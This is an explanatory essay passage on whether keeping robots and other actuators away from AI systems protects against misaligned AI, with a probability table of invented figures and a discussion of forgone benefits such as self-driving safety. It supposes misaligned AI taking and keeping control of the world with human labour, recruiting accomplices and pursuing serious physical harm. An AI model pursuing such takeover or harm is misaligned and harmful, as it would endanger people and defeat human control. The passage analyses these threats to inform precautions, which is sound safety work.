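Despite their disagreement, Cotra and Lee both believe that AI still needs human labour, which restrains it for now. But this need mainly restrains AI from killing everyone. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take and keep control of the world while people still did essential physical work. She suggests that thousands of people might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions and hopes that they would refuse. A misaligned system could also misjudge how much it depends on people, or pursue only a goal that it can reach before the power fails.

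Robots that could mine, build and repair would gradually remove this restraint, whichever AI system controlled them at first. A company that declined to build them would not preserve the restraint if others went ahead. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes enormous pressure to go ahead, because whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligent AI would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages. Withholding robots on this scale would therefore require agreement among competing companies and governments.

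### How the answer varies with ability

Without actuators of its own, a misaligned system may cause physical harm more slowly and on a smaller scale. It is also more likely to need accomplices, who may expose it. But withholding actuators does not change the system's aims, or what it can do with data, money and words.

How much protection this gives depends on the system's ability. Suppose that a system tries to cause serious physical harm, that it has a chance *a* of succeeding with its own machines and a chance *b* of succeeding through people or other people's machines, and that the two are independent. Its overall chance of success is then

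1 − (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

Without its own machines, the chance is just *b*. The figures below are invented.

| System | *a* | *b* | With own machines | Without them | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor planner | 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Skilled agent | 30% | 10% | 37% | 10% | 73% |
| Far more capable than people | 99% | 98% | 99.98% | 98% | 2% |

Withholding actuators removes almost all the danger from the poor planner, but that danger was already small. The skilled agent's chance of success falls the most, by 27 percentage points, compared with one point for the poor planner and two for the most capable system. If the harm would cost $1 billion, and assuming the system is misaligned, the expected savings would be about $270 million for the skilled agent, $10 million for the poor planner and $20 million for the most capable system.

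The real benefit of withholding actuators is probably smaller for capable systems, because one without machines may put more effort into the other routes. But the formula leaves out the value of delay. If a plan takes six months instead of six minutes, people who are looking for it have more chances to discover it.

Current agents probably belong between the first two rows. They can break into companies' networks, but the models in *Butter-Bench* often failed to deliver butter with a simple robot. Withholding actuators is a reasonable extra precaution for such systems and could matter more as they improve. It is a poor substitute for making a system's goals safe, because it gives proportionally the least protection against the systems that would be hardest to stop by other means.

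### The benefits forgone

According to Waymo's figures, its cars at their current mileage have about 42 fewer crashes a year involving serious injury or death than human drivers would. Taking the cars off the road to guard against misalignment would give up this benefit for little protection, since software built only to drive is unlikely to produce the kind of plot that withholding actuators is meant to prevent.

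The case for withholding actuators is stronger for general-purpose models, which can also plan, write code and negotiate with people. But denying them actuators entirely would rule out robots that could help disabled people at home or work near toxic chemicals in place of people. It would also stop AI-directed laboratory work such as GPT-5's experiments with Ginkgo.

Withholding only some actuators would preserve most of these benefits. Operators should keep general-purpose models away from a chemical reactor's automatic shutdown system, where a simple circuit is enough. Household help may require a general-purpose model, but a home robot can be light, slow and weak, and its owner can switch it off at the wall while it charges.
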